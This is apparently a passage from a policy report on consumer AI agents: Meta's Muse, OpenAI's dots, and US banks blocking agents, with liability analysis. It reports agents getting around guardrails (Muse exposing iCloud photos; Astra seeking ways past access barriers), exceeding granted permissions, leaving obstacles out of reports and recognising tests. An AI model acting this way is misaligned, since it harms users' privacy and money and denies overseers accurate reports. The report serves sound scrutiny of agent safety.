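In the most worrying post, someone had asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent got around its guardrails and exposed the person's private iCloud photos. The request was harmless, and nobody was attacking the agent. It apparently treated a restriction as an obstacle to finishing the task, so a better defence against prompt injection wouldn't necessarily have helped. Reuters doesn't say who could see the photos, and Meta did not respond to its questions about the incidents.

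These posts can't establish a failure rate, because Reuters doesn't say how many employees used Muse or how many tasks they gave it. People also tend to post about the best and worst results. But the posts show that a relatively small and technically skilled group was still running into serious failures just as Meta was opening Muse to the public.

Shah told Reuters that the extra months of work had allowed Muse to "cross the threshold" and "hit the minimum bar" for release to users. The criteria included safety, security, privacy and the model's performance. He also said it was impossible to promise that Muse would never make a mistake. Meta said the same in a blog post quoted by Engadget, adding that it expects its safeguards to make mistakes "much less frequent" and less damaging.

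Shah's account suggests that Meta had a standard and was willing to miss a launch date to meet it, but outsiders can't judge that standard without knowing what it was. Anthropic published an attack success rate for its pilot, which at least gave Simon Willison a figure to object to. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), gives neither an attack success rate nor a rate of mistakes. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* does cover prompt injection against the underlying model when it works as an agent. But much of Meta's safety case rests on Sentinel, and a test of the underlying model can't show how often Sentinel catches that model's mistakes.

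### The argument for releasing it to everyone

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants everyone to have a capable personal agent that works around the clock on their health, career and finances. A pilot for people who pay $200 a month gives the early benefits to those who need them least. Some of those benefits may be large. Wang said Muse had negotiated one cable bill down by $85 a month, according to International Business Times Australia's *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*. That is $1,020 a year, almost 38 times the yearly expected loss of $27 in the invented example from the start of the report. Meta chose to publicize this success, so the typical saving is probably much smaller.

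Broad release also reveals uses that no tester would think of. Meta's employees are mostly well-paid and understand software, so they are unlikely to discover what happens when Muse helps someone appeal a benefits decision, or reads the inbox of an 80-year-old who gets a lot of fraudulent mail. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its pilot. But this is more a reason to test with varied people than to test with millions. Meta could have invited 50,000 people of different ages and incomes, studied what went wrong, and then opened the app to everyone else.

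The best safety argument for Muse is that it is safer than OpenClaw. People determined to have an agent read their email are better off with Muse's Sentinel and credential store than with OpenClaw, which runs unsealed on a laptop and uses skills written by strangers. If Meta had waited another six months, some of those people would have used OpenClaw in the meantime, since version 2.0 had just made it easier to use.

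How much this matters depends on what Muse's users would have done without it. OpenClaw had a few hundred thousand GitHub stars, probably mostly from people comfortable with code. Muse reached millions of phones within weeks, and Meta advertises it as needing "no technical experience". Most of its users had probably never considered installing OpenClaw. Some might have paid for ChatGPT or Claude, but many would have used no agent at all. Muse reduced the risk for people who would otherwise have used OpenClaw but created a new risk for a much larger group, so the total harm could rise even if Muse is far safer per user.

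Small risks also become visible when an agent has many users. At a hypothetical rate of one hijacking per 1,000 users a year, 2.5 million daily users would suffer about 2,500 hijackings a year, or about seven a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does and who bears it, but a company that releases an agent to everyone at once has little time to find out.

The argument for waiting is strongest where delay has already helped. According to Shah, Muse fell short of the bar in April and met it in September, so five months of work made it better. The iCloud incident suggests that another month might have improved it further. But waiting also keeps the agent from people who would have saved money or time with it, and some problems appear only in real use. A staged release would have kept these drawbacks fairly small, because Meta could have added users as it fixed the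 problems that earlier ones found.

Meta also has a commercial reason to move quickly. Zuckerberg said in September that the company keeps Muse free for most use because it expects to take a small fee from transactions. That business depends on large numbers of people letting an agent buy things. The arguments for broad access may still be right, but Meta's interest is a reason to want evidence for them from someone else.

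### What has happened since the launch

Outside researchers found a serious flaw within two weeks. On 21 September Patrick Wardle, a security researcher formerly at the US National Security Agency, disclosed that malware already running on a Mac could take over the owner's Muse session. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, reports that Wardle used a hijacked session to get the location of a linked iPhone. He also demonstrated writing files and taking photos, according to Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a big hit*. Meta fixed the Mac app within a day.

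The attack required malware to be running on the victim's Mac already, which limits how many people it could have reached. Such malware is harmful even without Muse, but Muse gave it a single place to use permissions that the owner had granted for other purposes, without having to obtain each one itself. Sentinel and the approval requests may offer little protection here, because the attacker gives instructions as the user.

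A second flaw, in the isolation of Muse's virtual machine, came to light in October. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that a Muse user could have broken out of the virtual machine and reached sensitive databases inside Meta. Meta's checks were good enough for it to fix the flaw before the public could use Muse, but the timing suggests it had little time to spare. A failure of isolation could also do more harm at once than a failure of any other safeguard, because isolation separates each user from everyone else.

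Muse has gained users much faster than anyone outside Meta could have tested it. *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported those totals on 1 October. Less than three weeks later, Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta, supera 10 milhões de downloads nos EUA* (2026) reported a Sensor Tower estimate of 10.9 million downloads, 10.2 million of them in the United States. Sensor Tower put daily users at 2.5 million on 16 October. People evidently find Muse useful enough to keep opening it, though the figures don't show how many have connected an inbox or how often Muse has done something they didn't want.

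Amazon, however, blocked Muse from its shop, saying that the agent didn't identify itself as an AI and that Meta had no permission to use the site this way. The Blaze reports that United Airlines has blocked unauthorised agents from booking flights. Columbus found that employers' security teams had no central way to see what Muse could access, so an employee might connect a work account without the employer knowing.

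In September Meta announced a version of Muse for small businesses that can manage stock and talk to customers, which exposes more people to the agent's mistakes. A Meta executive said that owners who use Muse report saving one to three hours a day. In November Meta opened Muse to adults in the UK.

At launch, Meta also promised an encrypted version for later in 2026. Only the user would hold the key to the whole virtual machine, so Meta could not read the data or the conversations. This would protect people who never chose to use Meta's service in a way that approval requests can't. If a friend's email about her divorce passed through the machine, Meta could not read it.

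Encryption would not stop a hijacked agent from leaking that email, because Muse still has to read it to work. It could also make attacks harder to study. To learn from attacks on real users, OpenAI and Anthropic need to see some of what happened. If Meta can't look inside the machine, it may have to depend on users to notice and report problems.

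## ChatGPT dots: keeping an always-on agent within its instructions

OpenAI's dots are agents that keep working without being asked. A dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, connects to the user's email, calendar and other apps, and looks for useful things to do. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a tester whose dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

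OpenAI released dots more gradually than Meta released Muse. On 29 September 2026 it offered them in selected markets to subscribers to its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, and to Business Premium. Enterprise customers could try a beta if their administrator switched it on, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. On 19 November OpenAI began a test with a small group of subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. On 2 December it opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, which the September release had left out. Users must be 18 or over, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026). Dots are now on by default for Enterprise customers. OpenAI has announced no date for free users and had "no specifics to share" when Engadget asked for one, according to *OpenAI brings its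 Dots personal agents to users*.

### What a dot has to remember

Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked, and follows only its user's instructions, can do more than the user authorised. An agent that runs for months has many more chances to do so. When someone asks an agent to book a haircut, they give permission just before it acts. A dot may act today on something the user said three weeks ago about a different job, so it has to remember what the user authorised, for which task, and for how long.

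Suppose Maria's accountant emails to ask for her last three payslips. Her dot finds them, drafts a reply and asks whether to send it. She answers, "Yes, and you don't need to check with me about these." A week later, a mortgage broker she once contacted asks for the same payslips. The dot finds Maria's answer in its notes and sends them. Maria had already chosen another lender, so the dot has disclosed her earnings to a company she no longer deals with.

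The dot extended Maria's permission beyond the purpose she gave it for. She did say that the dot needn't check, but by "these" she meant emails to her accountant about her tax return, and the dot took the word to mean any email with payslips attached. The broker is genuine, and nobody attacked the dot.

A human assistant would probably work out the limits of Maria's answer from knowing why she has an accountant, but a dot has to infer them from what it has kept of the conversation. If it kept only a note that it can send Maria's payslips without checking with her, it has lost the recipient and the purpose, much as Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent may have lost her instruction to ask first. The permission should also expire. If Maria changes accountants next year, the old one should stop getting her payslips, but she may not think to tell the dot.

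Defences against prompt injection don't help much with this. A detector has no hostile text to find. CaMeL could stop the email only if someone had written a policy on who may see payslips.

A dot can also carry information from one task to another. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a user asks for a chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation the model can see mentions a severe peanut allergy. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the latest version on his Substack, reports that OpenAI considers it wrong for the model either to ignore the allergy or to tell the new restaurant about it without asking the user. The model should ask whether to add a note. Mowshowitz agreed with the principle but found the example odd, because pad thai normally comes with peanuts.

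Under the Model Spec, a later instruction from the same person normally overrides an earlier one. But if a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and then asks for a cake, the model should check that they mean to override the earlier rule. This check is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped Maria, who never gave a second instruction. The Model Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and they don't always behave that way.

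### The controls

OpenAI's firmest control applies during what it calls "proactive research", when a dot looks for work to do. The dot then has read-only access to connected apps. It can't send messages, change anything in an app, or control the browser or the user's computer. OpenAI builds this limit into the tools, so it should hold even if the dot's memory of its permissions is wrong. Maria's dot couldn't answer the broker while searching her inbox for useful work. But it could find the broker's request there and take it up as a task, and the other controls would then have to stop the email.

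Dots come with built-in rules for when to act alone and when to ask. Users can add rules that let a dot take an action on its own, make it ask first, or block the action. They can also set permissions for each app. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the standard account-wide setting has no option to allow all actions, though the setting for an individual app may have one.

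If Maria had told her dot to ask before sending any email, she would have had a chance to stop the payslips. A rule allowing it to send email would have let them through. She could have written a narrower rule letting it send payslips only to her accountant, but people seldom do that until something has gone wrong. Meta's Muse handles part of this better, at least in principle, because a user can limit a permission to one task or a period of time.

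OpenAI also uses automatic approval, which it calls auto-review, for actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information. Auto-review is the control most likely to catch Maria's dot, because the reviewing model can compare the email to the broker with what she said. But that model also has to interpret what she meant by "these".

Users must always do some tasks themselves, such as changing a password. This makes it harder for an attacker to use a dot with inbox access to take over the user's other accounts. A dot can still log in to websites with the user's saved passwords, though OpenAI says the model never sees them.

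The activity view, also new in December, shows what a dot is working on, what it is watching in the background and what it has recently finished. The user can delete tasks from the list. This should help with permissions that are no longer needed, since Maria might notice that her dot was still handling requests from an accountant she no longer used. But the view would show her the email to the broker only after the dot had sent it.

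Correcting what a dot has learned is harder. Engadget reports that a user can ask a dot not to use certain information but can't delete individual memories without deleting the whole dot. Maria could tell hers that it had misunderstood her, but she would then have to trust it to remember the correction.

### How well dots keep to their scope

On launch day, OpenAI added an appendix on dots to its safety report for GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered them. Several tests in the appendix deal with errors of scope.

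In one test, something changed while the dot was partway through a task, such as the user withdrawing a permission. The dot responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. OpenAI says the four failures involved some ambiguity about what the dot was allowed to do. The results suggest that dots usually obey a clear change of instructions, though 17 episodes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about 16%.

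The next test is closer to Maria's case. The dot did a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a final one, all in the same simulated workplace. What it was allowed to do often changed between tasks, and the user didn't tell it. It had to work out the limits from business records, earlier decisions, common sense and its confirmation policy, which is OpenAI's written instructions on when to ask the user.

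The dot exceeded its scope in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI rated all of these violations as moderate rather than severe. Its examples of moderate violations are editing a shared document and carrying information between unrelated tasks, which it says a reasonable user might not strongly object to. Other people might, such as a friend whose medical news the dot carries from one task into another.

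Some increase is unavoidable because more tasks mean more chances to go wrong. If the chance of a violation per intervening task had stayed the same, the rate would have risen from 8.6% to about 16%. The rest of the increase could be luck, or a longer history could make each decision harder. Even with a constant chance per task, a dot would exceed its scope at least once in about 60% of sequences with 50 intervening tasks. This is a rough extrapolation from two points in a deliberately difficult test, but 50 tasks isn't many for an agent meant to work every day for months.

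Giving the model an explicit reasoning budget reduced violations in the longer sequence but not in the shorter one. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the dot made some of these errors through too little reasoning, while it still had the information it needed.

OpenAI also tested whether auto-review catches such mistakes. It took records of its own employees' dots and edited them so that one action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the part of a message that gave permission. It made 30 cases in each of six categories, including data disclosure, spending and destructive actions. Auto-review generally did well, but slightly less so when it was unclear what the user had authorised. With only 30 cases per category, even a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%.

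This weakness matters because the two models are likely to make mistakes on the same cases. If Maria's answer is ambiguous enough to mislead her dot, it may mislead the reviewer too, so the combined protection could be weaker than you would expect from their separate results.

Another test measured what Astra does when it runs into a barrier, such as a message denying access to a file. In about 15% to 17% of attempts, it looked for a way around the barrier. The rate was much the same whether Astra had four simulated minutes or a simulated year to finish. These were mostly low-stakes situations, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have stopped some of the attempts. But Muse apparently made the same kind of mistake when it got around its guardrails and exposed someone's iCloud photos.

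The results for hijacking were much better. OpenAI sent dots 50,000 simulated emails in 100 batches, including 16,600 attacks written by GPT-Red, its automated attacker. None of the attacks succeeded. An agent might be more cautious when a third of its emails are hostile, so OpenAI also had GPT-Red refine one email at a time against a dot that had seen none of the earlier attempts. All 2,638 of those attempts failed too.

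Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and in when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI tightened the confirmation policy in response, and says this dealt with the problems in the situations it retested, even when the user had told the dot never to ask permission. It says some known vulnerabilities remain, but that attackers typically need a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

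The tests don't measure how often either kind of failure happens in real use. But they suggest that attacks are no longer the main weakness of a dot running on Astra, which resisted thousands of hostile emails but lost track of its permissions in up to a fifth of the chained-task samples.

### What the 3% figure means

The most widely reported result comes from an earlier test of Astra itself, in the simulated workplaces where it sometimes made unauthorised transactions. OpenAI classes these transactions as "misaligned outcomes", along with errors such as sending data to the wrong place. Under the default confirmation policy, Astra produced a misaligned outcome in 3.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table also shows the results without the policy.

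| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Both models faced the same tests, so this is good evidence that Astra is better at staying within its scope. OpenAI made the tests hard on purpose, and most errands are much simpler, so a dot won't necessarily go wrong in three out of every 100 everyday tasks.

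The everyday failure rate depends on how often real tasks are that difficult, and OpenAI hasn't published a figure for this. If we guess that one task in 50 is, and that the others never go wrong, the failure rate would be 3% of one in 50, or 0.06%. Someone who gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year would then see 0.6 failures a year on average. But a dot finds work for itself, and if it took on 10,000 tasks a year, the same rate would produce six failures.

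The everyday rate could also be worse than the test rate if a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI says readers should consider its alignment results alongside its findings on this "evaluation awareness". OpenAI's research list, *Safety Systems*, includes a study of why agents behave differently in safety tests and in real use.

OpenAI ran dots through a harder version of the workplace test, using the cases most likely to cause trouble and a confirmation policy written for always-on agents. The rate of severe misalignment was 0.84%, slightly lower than the same model's rate in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the always-on design didn't appear to increase severe failures. The 0.84% can't be compared with the 3.0% because it comes from different cases and counts only severe outcomes.

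The confirmation policy cut Sol's failures by more than half but Astra's by only about an eighth, and it made no real difference to how often Astra sent data to the wrong place. This may be because Astra already asks when it notices a doubtful step, so most of its remaining failures come from steps it doesn't recognise as doubtful. Telling a model to ask when it lacks permission doesn't help if it wrongly believes it has permission, so Maria's dot would have followed such a policy and still sent the payslips.

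### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

The day before dots came out, Reuters published *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back to give itself more time to meet its safety standards.

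This is better evidence of a working standard than a company's statement that it has one, because OpenAI gave up a planned release of its most valuable kind of product. It also means a newer model isn't automatically better at following instructions. A dot's behaviour depends on the model behind it, which OpenAI can change without the user doing anything.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. According to the system card findings quoted in Mowshowitz's review on thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving work as an agent. This suggests that OpenAI fixed whatever had gone wrong with GPT-6.1 but made little further progress on keeping agents within scope, so the large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra may not be the start of a trend.

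The new models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Suppose a gym's website rejects a dot's request to cancel a membership. If the dot reports only that it submitted the request, the user may keep paying for months. People can't watch an agent that works all day, so they depend on its reports much more than someone watching a browser extension does.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to get harder. He may be right, but the scores don't show whether he is, because a model that behaves well because it detects a test gets the same score as one that would behave well anyway. Records of how the model behaves in real use would be more informative.

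It isn't clear how much of this applies to dots. In December, OpenAI said it had "expanded the family of models that power them" but didn't name the new models in its announcement. The September results are for a dot running on GPT-6 Astra, and a new Plus subscriber's dot may run on a different model.

### Asking less often

When OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers, it also announced that a dot is now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" but still checks before important actions.

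The change spares users repeated requests for approval. If a user has told a dot to send the same sales report to the same manager every Friday, being asked again each week is a nuisance, and a dot that asks too often may not be worth having. People also tend to approve repeated requests out of habit, so the extra questions protect them less than they seem to.

The risk is that the dot has to judge whether the user has already given permission, which dots and their reviewer had difficulty doing in OpenAI's own tests. Asking the user is unnecessary if the dot is right, but if it is wrong, the question gives the user a chance to correct it before any harm is done. Maria's dot judged that it already had permission to send the payslips.

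As a rough calculation, suppose a dot skips 20 permission questions a week because it treats the actions as already authorised. At ten seconds a question, this saves the user almost three hours a year. If the dot is wrong about one action in 100, it also takes about ten unauthorised actions a year. Participants in Yan's study approved about 40% of the actions that exceeded an assistant's scope, so an equally attentive user would have stopped about six of those ten if asked.

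Whether that is a good trade depends on what the six actions are. Most people would accept a few unnecessary edits to a shared document, but few would accept an agent sending their payslips to a stranger. OpenAI's promise to keep checking before important actions is meant to separate these cases, but how important an action is also depends on context. The emails to Maria's accountant and to the broker have the same attachment, but she wanted only the first.

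The change also partly reverses an earlier one. Before the September launch, OpenAI tightened the confirmation policy because testers had found problems with when dots asked for approval. By December it wanted them to ask less often about permissions they already had. Both changes could be right if dots have become better at telling which permissions still apply. OpenAI says they have become better at judging when to go ahead and when to check.

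OpenAI's announcement gives no figures to support this, such as how many fewer questions dots ask or how often they wrongly assume they have permission. It also doesn't explain how a dot decides that an old permission covers a new action. OpenAI refers readers to the dots system card for how it tests its protections, but the tests it published there at launch covered dots as they were before the change.

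OpenAI could test this by running its existing sequences of chained tasks on both the September and December versions of dots, then publishing the number of questions and scope violations for each. If questions fell and violations didn't rise, dots would have become better at remembering what their users allowed. If questions fell but violations rose, users could at least see how many more unwanted actions they were accepting in return for fewer interruptions.

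## US banks: blocking agents from customer accounts

A dot that misjudges its permission may send a payslip to the wrong person, and an agent with a bank login could make the same mistake with money. In October 2026, about a month after Meta released Muse, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and the brokerage Charles Schwab all restricted outside companies' agents. Until then, developers and users had mostly decided what an agent could do in an account, but the banks now claimed a right to refuse access.

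### What each bank did

On 13 October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts, and he named Muse and Instinct. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. The next day Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that a person should approve any money leaving an account. The Paypers reported that Bank of America was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it worked out who is liable for payments the agents make.

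Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions. Morgan Stanley has started blocking them, although it told CBS News that it had seen no unauthorised agent activity on its platforms (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*). Wells Fargo lets customers use agents, but at their own risk under terms that took effect on 24 November.

Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by AI agents to move clients' money, according to National Law Review. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report* quotes Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, as saying the number was low because people weren't using agents that way in their financial lives. The number may also be low because Schwab can count only the agents it recognises.

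### What the agents were doing

On 22 October Axios reported that banks had found outside agents operating in customer accounts. In many cases the customers had handed over their usernames and passwords. Some agents had also contacted the banks' call centres, and CBS News described one that phoned to complain without first consulting the account holder.

The coverage used "unauthorised" both for agents the bank hadn't approved, even if they were doing exactly what the customer asked, and for actions the customer didn't want, which are more worrying. Madison Mills of Axios told CBS News that the agents were largely following their users' instructions, though her team had also found what looked like actions that users had not authorised. A banking source quoted by Gulf News cautioned against automatically calling an agent's activity unauthorised when the customer had voluntarily shared the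 login.

Axios did not say how many accounts were involved or identify any confirmed losses, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. A second IBTimes UK article, *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, says the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers.

The claim that some agents exceeded their instructions is plausible, since OpenAI's dots did so in the company's own tests. But a bank can't easily confirm it, because the bank can see an attempt to move $500 but not the customer's instruction, which is in a conversation on another company's servers. Unless the customer complains, the bank has to guess whether the agent exceeded its instructions or the customer asked for something unusual.

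### Why the banks object

A bank that receives the right password normally assumes its customer has logged in. According to Mint, banks find it hard to tell one agent from another, or an agent following instructions from one that has started acting independently. This is compatible with the banking source's claim that banks typically spot and block agents' transactions, because a bank could notice that software is operating its website without knowing whose software it is or what the customer told it to do. Sharing a login also undermines the second login step, which is supposed to confirm that the customer is present.

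Some payments are hard to reverse. "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer," Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of Wealth.com, told The Daily Upside for *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*. If an agent sends money to a thief, the thief can move it on before the customer notices. Mint reports that some banks have also drawn up "day after" plans for an incident that disrupts customers' access. Such plans make sense because an attack on one popular agent could affect thousands of a bank's customers at once.

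These are good reasons to refuse shared passwords. But blocking agents also gives developers a reason to disguise them, because agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let companies know when a personal agent is acting for a customer. A bank could then set a lower transfer limit for the agent than for its user. The bank still wouldn't know whether the customer wanted a particular payment. Meta also has little reason to use Poppy with banks that respond by blocking Muse.

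### Deposits that earn almost nothing

The banks also have money at stake. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an agent could automatically move spare cash to an account that pays between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, three of the largest banks, hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that paying 3% on all those deposits would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

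This estimate assumes that the banks would pay 3% on every dollar. Many customers would leave their money where it was, and some of it has to stay available for next week's bills. Paying 3% on a quarter of these deposits would cost the banks about $12 billion. That is still a strong reason to dislike agents that move money, and The Paypers reports that US lenders have raised the possible loss of deposits with regulators. Slok is concerned about lending as well as bank profits, because banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans.

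Customers would gain most of what the banks would lose. Someone who keeps $10,000 in a checking account at 0.1% earns $10 a year, but would earn $330 at 3.3%. The extra $320 is almost 12 times the expected loss of $27 in the invented example from the start of the report.

But an agent could get the customer most of that $320 without permission to move money. With read-only access, it could notice the idle $10,000 and recommend a better account, and the customer could make the transfer in a few minutes. The restrictions therefore cost attentive customers little, but they cost more for people who never get round to following the advice, and those people are also the most profitable depositors.

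The commercial motive is a reason to check whether a bank restricts agents more than security requires, though it doesn't make the security argument wrong. JPMorgan has given no date for letting outside agents act directly in accounts. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that the bank is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to sweep customers' idle money. If JPMorgan lets its own software move that money but still refuses outside agents that meet the same security standards, protecting deposits will look like a better explanation than security.

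### The case for letting agents in

David Sacks, a technology investor whom CBS News describes as the White House AI czar, responded to the Axios report by saying that most of the activity came from customers sharing their logins so that agents could act for them. He wrote that this might break a bank's terms, but that "these are in no way cyberattacks". He wanted banks to support agents that act for their users, and gave American Express as an example. Its customers can give Muse access to their accounts through an authorised connection, then limit or revoke that access.

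Sacks partly agrees with the banks. According to The Blaze, he called read-only access a sensible interim step and said that full access with the customer's login was "a different risk category". Citi already permits read-only access, and Schwab is building it. Sacks and the banks disagree about what should come next and whether banks may take as long as they like.

The best argument for the customers is that the money is theirs. They can already authorise an accountant to see their statements or give a relative power of attorney. Customers whose poor eyesight makes a bank's website hard to use might benefit most from an agent. But a bank can learn from a power of attorney who is acting and what they may do, which it can't learn from a shared password. The argument therefore supports banks offering agents authorised access, with limits the bank enforces, more than it supports letting customers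 hand over their passwords.

US law is still unsettled on how far a bank must cooperate with agents. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share account data, free of charge, with third parties their customers had authorised. Banking groups sued, a federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule, and the bureau is now rewriting it. One open question, according to National Law Review, is who counts as a customer's authorised representative. Even the original rule was about sharing data, so it wouldn't have forced a bank to let an agent move money.

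### Who pays for the agent's mistake?

Suppose Daniel gives an agent his bank password and asks it to pay a plumber $400. The agent misreads the invoice and sends $4,000, and the plumber won't return the difference.

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits what a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. If someone steals a debit card and the customer reports it within two business days of finding out, the limit is $50. But the definition of "unauthorised" excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the card or password to, unless the customer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary applies this exclusion even when the person does more than the customer allowed. If Daniel lent his brother a debit card to withdraw $50 and his brother took $500, Daniel would bear the loss.

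The rule was written with people in mind, so how it applies to software is uncertain. But the two most obvious readings go against Daniel. If giving the agent his password counts as giving it to the company that runs the agent, he has given that company access to his account. If the agent is only a tool, he made the transfer himself.

A hijacking is harder to classify, because the text of Regulation E doesn't settle whether the resulting transfer is unauthorised. Suppose a planted instruction in the invoice makes the agent send $4,000 to a thief. Under the commentary to the rule, a transfer is unauthorised if the thief obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery, but this thief never had the password. Daniel could argue that the thief initiated the transfer by deceiving the agent. The bank could answer that the agent initiated it, and that Daniel had given the agent access to his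 account.

The banks' new terms try to make customers responsible for what their agents do. Wells Fargo treats every transaction an agent initiates as authorised by the customer and disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do. From 1 January 2027, Chase's terms will say that a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. The Blaze reports that Citi's terms also make customers responsible for an agent's mistakes.

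For the overpaid plumber, such terms add little to Regulation E. They would matter more after a hijacking, but the bank might not be able to rely on them. Under federal law, a contract can't take away a customer's protection against unauthorised transfers, so the customer would keep that protection if a court decided that the thief's transfer was unauthorised.

Daniel can protect himself from further losses by telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission. National Law Review advises banks to make sure they can act on such a notice, for example by changing the customer's login details. A note on Daniel's file won't block the agent if the bank can't tell which logins are the agent's and which are his.

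Making the customer pay also puts the loss on the person least able to prevent it. Daniel can't inspect the agent's safeguards, as the developer can, or look for patterns across thousands of payments, as the bank can. A bank or developer that doesn't pay for these losses has less reason to look for them.

A credit card gives Daniel more protection, though with a similar gap. Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, limits his liability for unauthorised use to $50, but its commentary makes him liable if someone he trusted with the card exceeds his instructions. He can also dispute some charges he did authorise, such as those for goods that never arrived, and withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. This helps when the shop is at fault. But if the agent orders 40 light bulbs when Daniel wanted four, and the shop delivers 40, the shop has done nothing wrong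 and Daniel has to hope it accepts returns.

### Limiting what an agent can spend

Controlled ways of connecting an agent reduce these problems by limiting the loss from any one failure. Suppose Daniel has $8,000 in his checking account and a credit card with a $5,000 limit. The table shows roughly the most he could lose directly from one failure.

| What Daniel gives the agent | What it could do | Largest direct loss |
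|---|---|---|
| His bank password | Transfer money to anyone | $8,000 |
| A read-only connection | See balances and transactions | $0 |
| A shop account with a saved card | Order anything the shop sells | $5,000, less any refunds |
| A one-time card | Make one purchase | The price of that purchase |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Make a purchase that Daniel approves | The total he approved |

Citi's read-only access works through certain open banking providers, companies that pass account data to other apps with the customer's permission. Schwab is developing a connection that would let agents look up balances and do research. It plans to use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI software to other services. IBTimes UK points out that the standard doesn't make a connection read-only. Schwab has to impose that restriction itself, and a deceived agent can't remove it.

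How an agent gets read-only access also matters, because it determines whether users share their bank password with a third party. Muse can use the data-sharing service Plaid to analyse spending. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) explains that users either give Plaid their bank login or approve the connection through the bank's own site.

The zero in the table covers only money the agent moves itself. A read-only agent can still leak what it reads, and a list of transactions can reveal a person's salary, doctor and place of worship. A thief who knows Daniel's balance and his last three purchases could also phone him and convincingly pretend to be his bank.

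Muse's one-time card, which comes from Stripe's Link service, is useless to a thief who steals the number after the purchase. In the invented example, a user has a one in 1,000 chance of a hijacking each year. If each hijacking emptied an $8,000 account, a million users would lose $8 million a year. If each hijacking cost the user one $60 purchase, they would lose $60,000. The agent is just as easy to deceive in the second case, but attackers gain far less, so fewer should try.

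OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It first offered the service to US subscribers on its Pro plan, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). In December it added Plus subscribers and named Chase as another partner.

When a dot is ready to buy something, the user sees the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The payment network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so the dot and the shop never receive the real number. Each approval creates a record of what the user authorised, as The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes.

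That record could settle many disputes that a shared password leaves open. If Daniel approved four light bulbs for $12 and the charge is $120, he can show he didn't agree to it. But if the screen said 40 bulbs and he approved without reading it, the record helps the bank. Daniel could get used to giving his fingerprint as automatically as he clicks "OK", though he can't lose more than the total on the screen.

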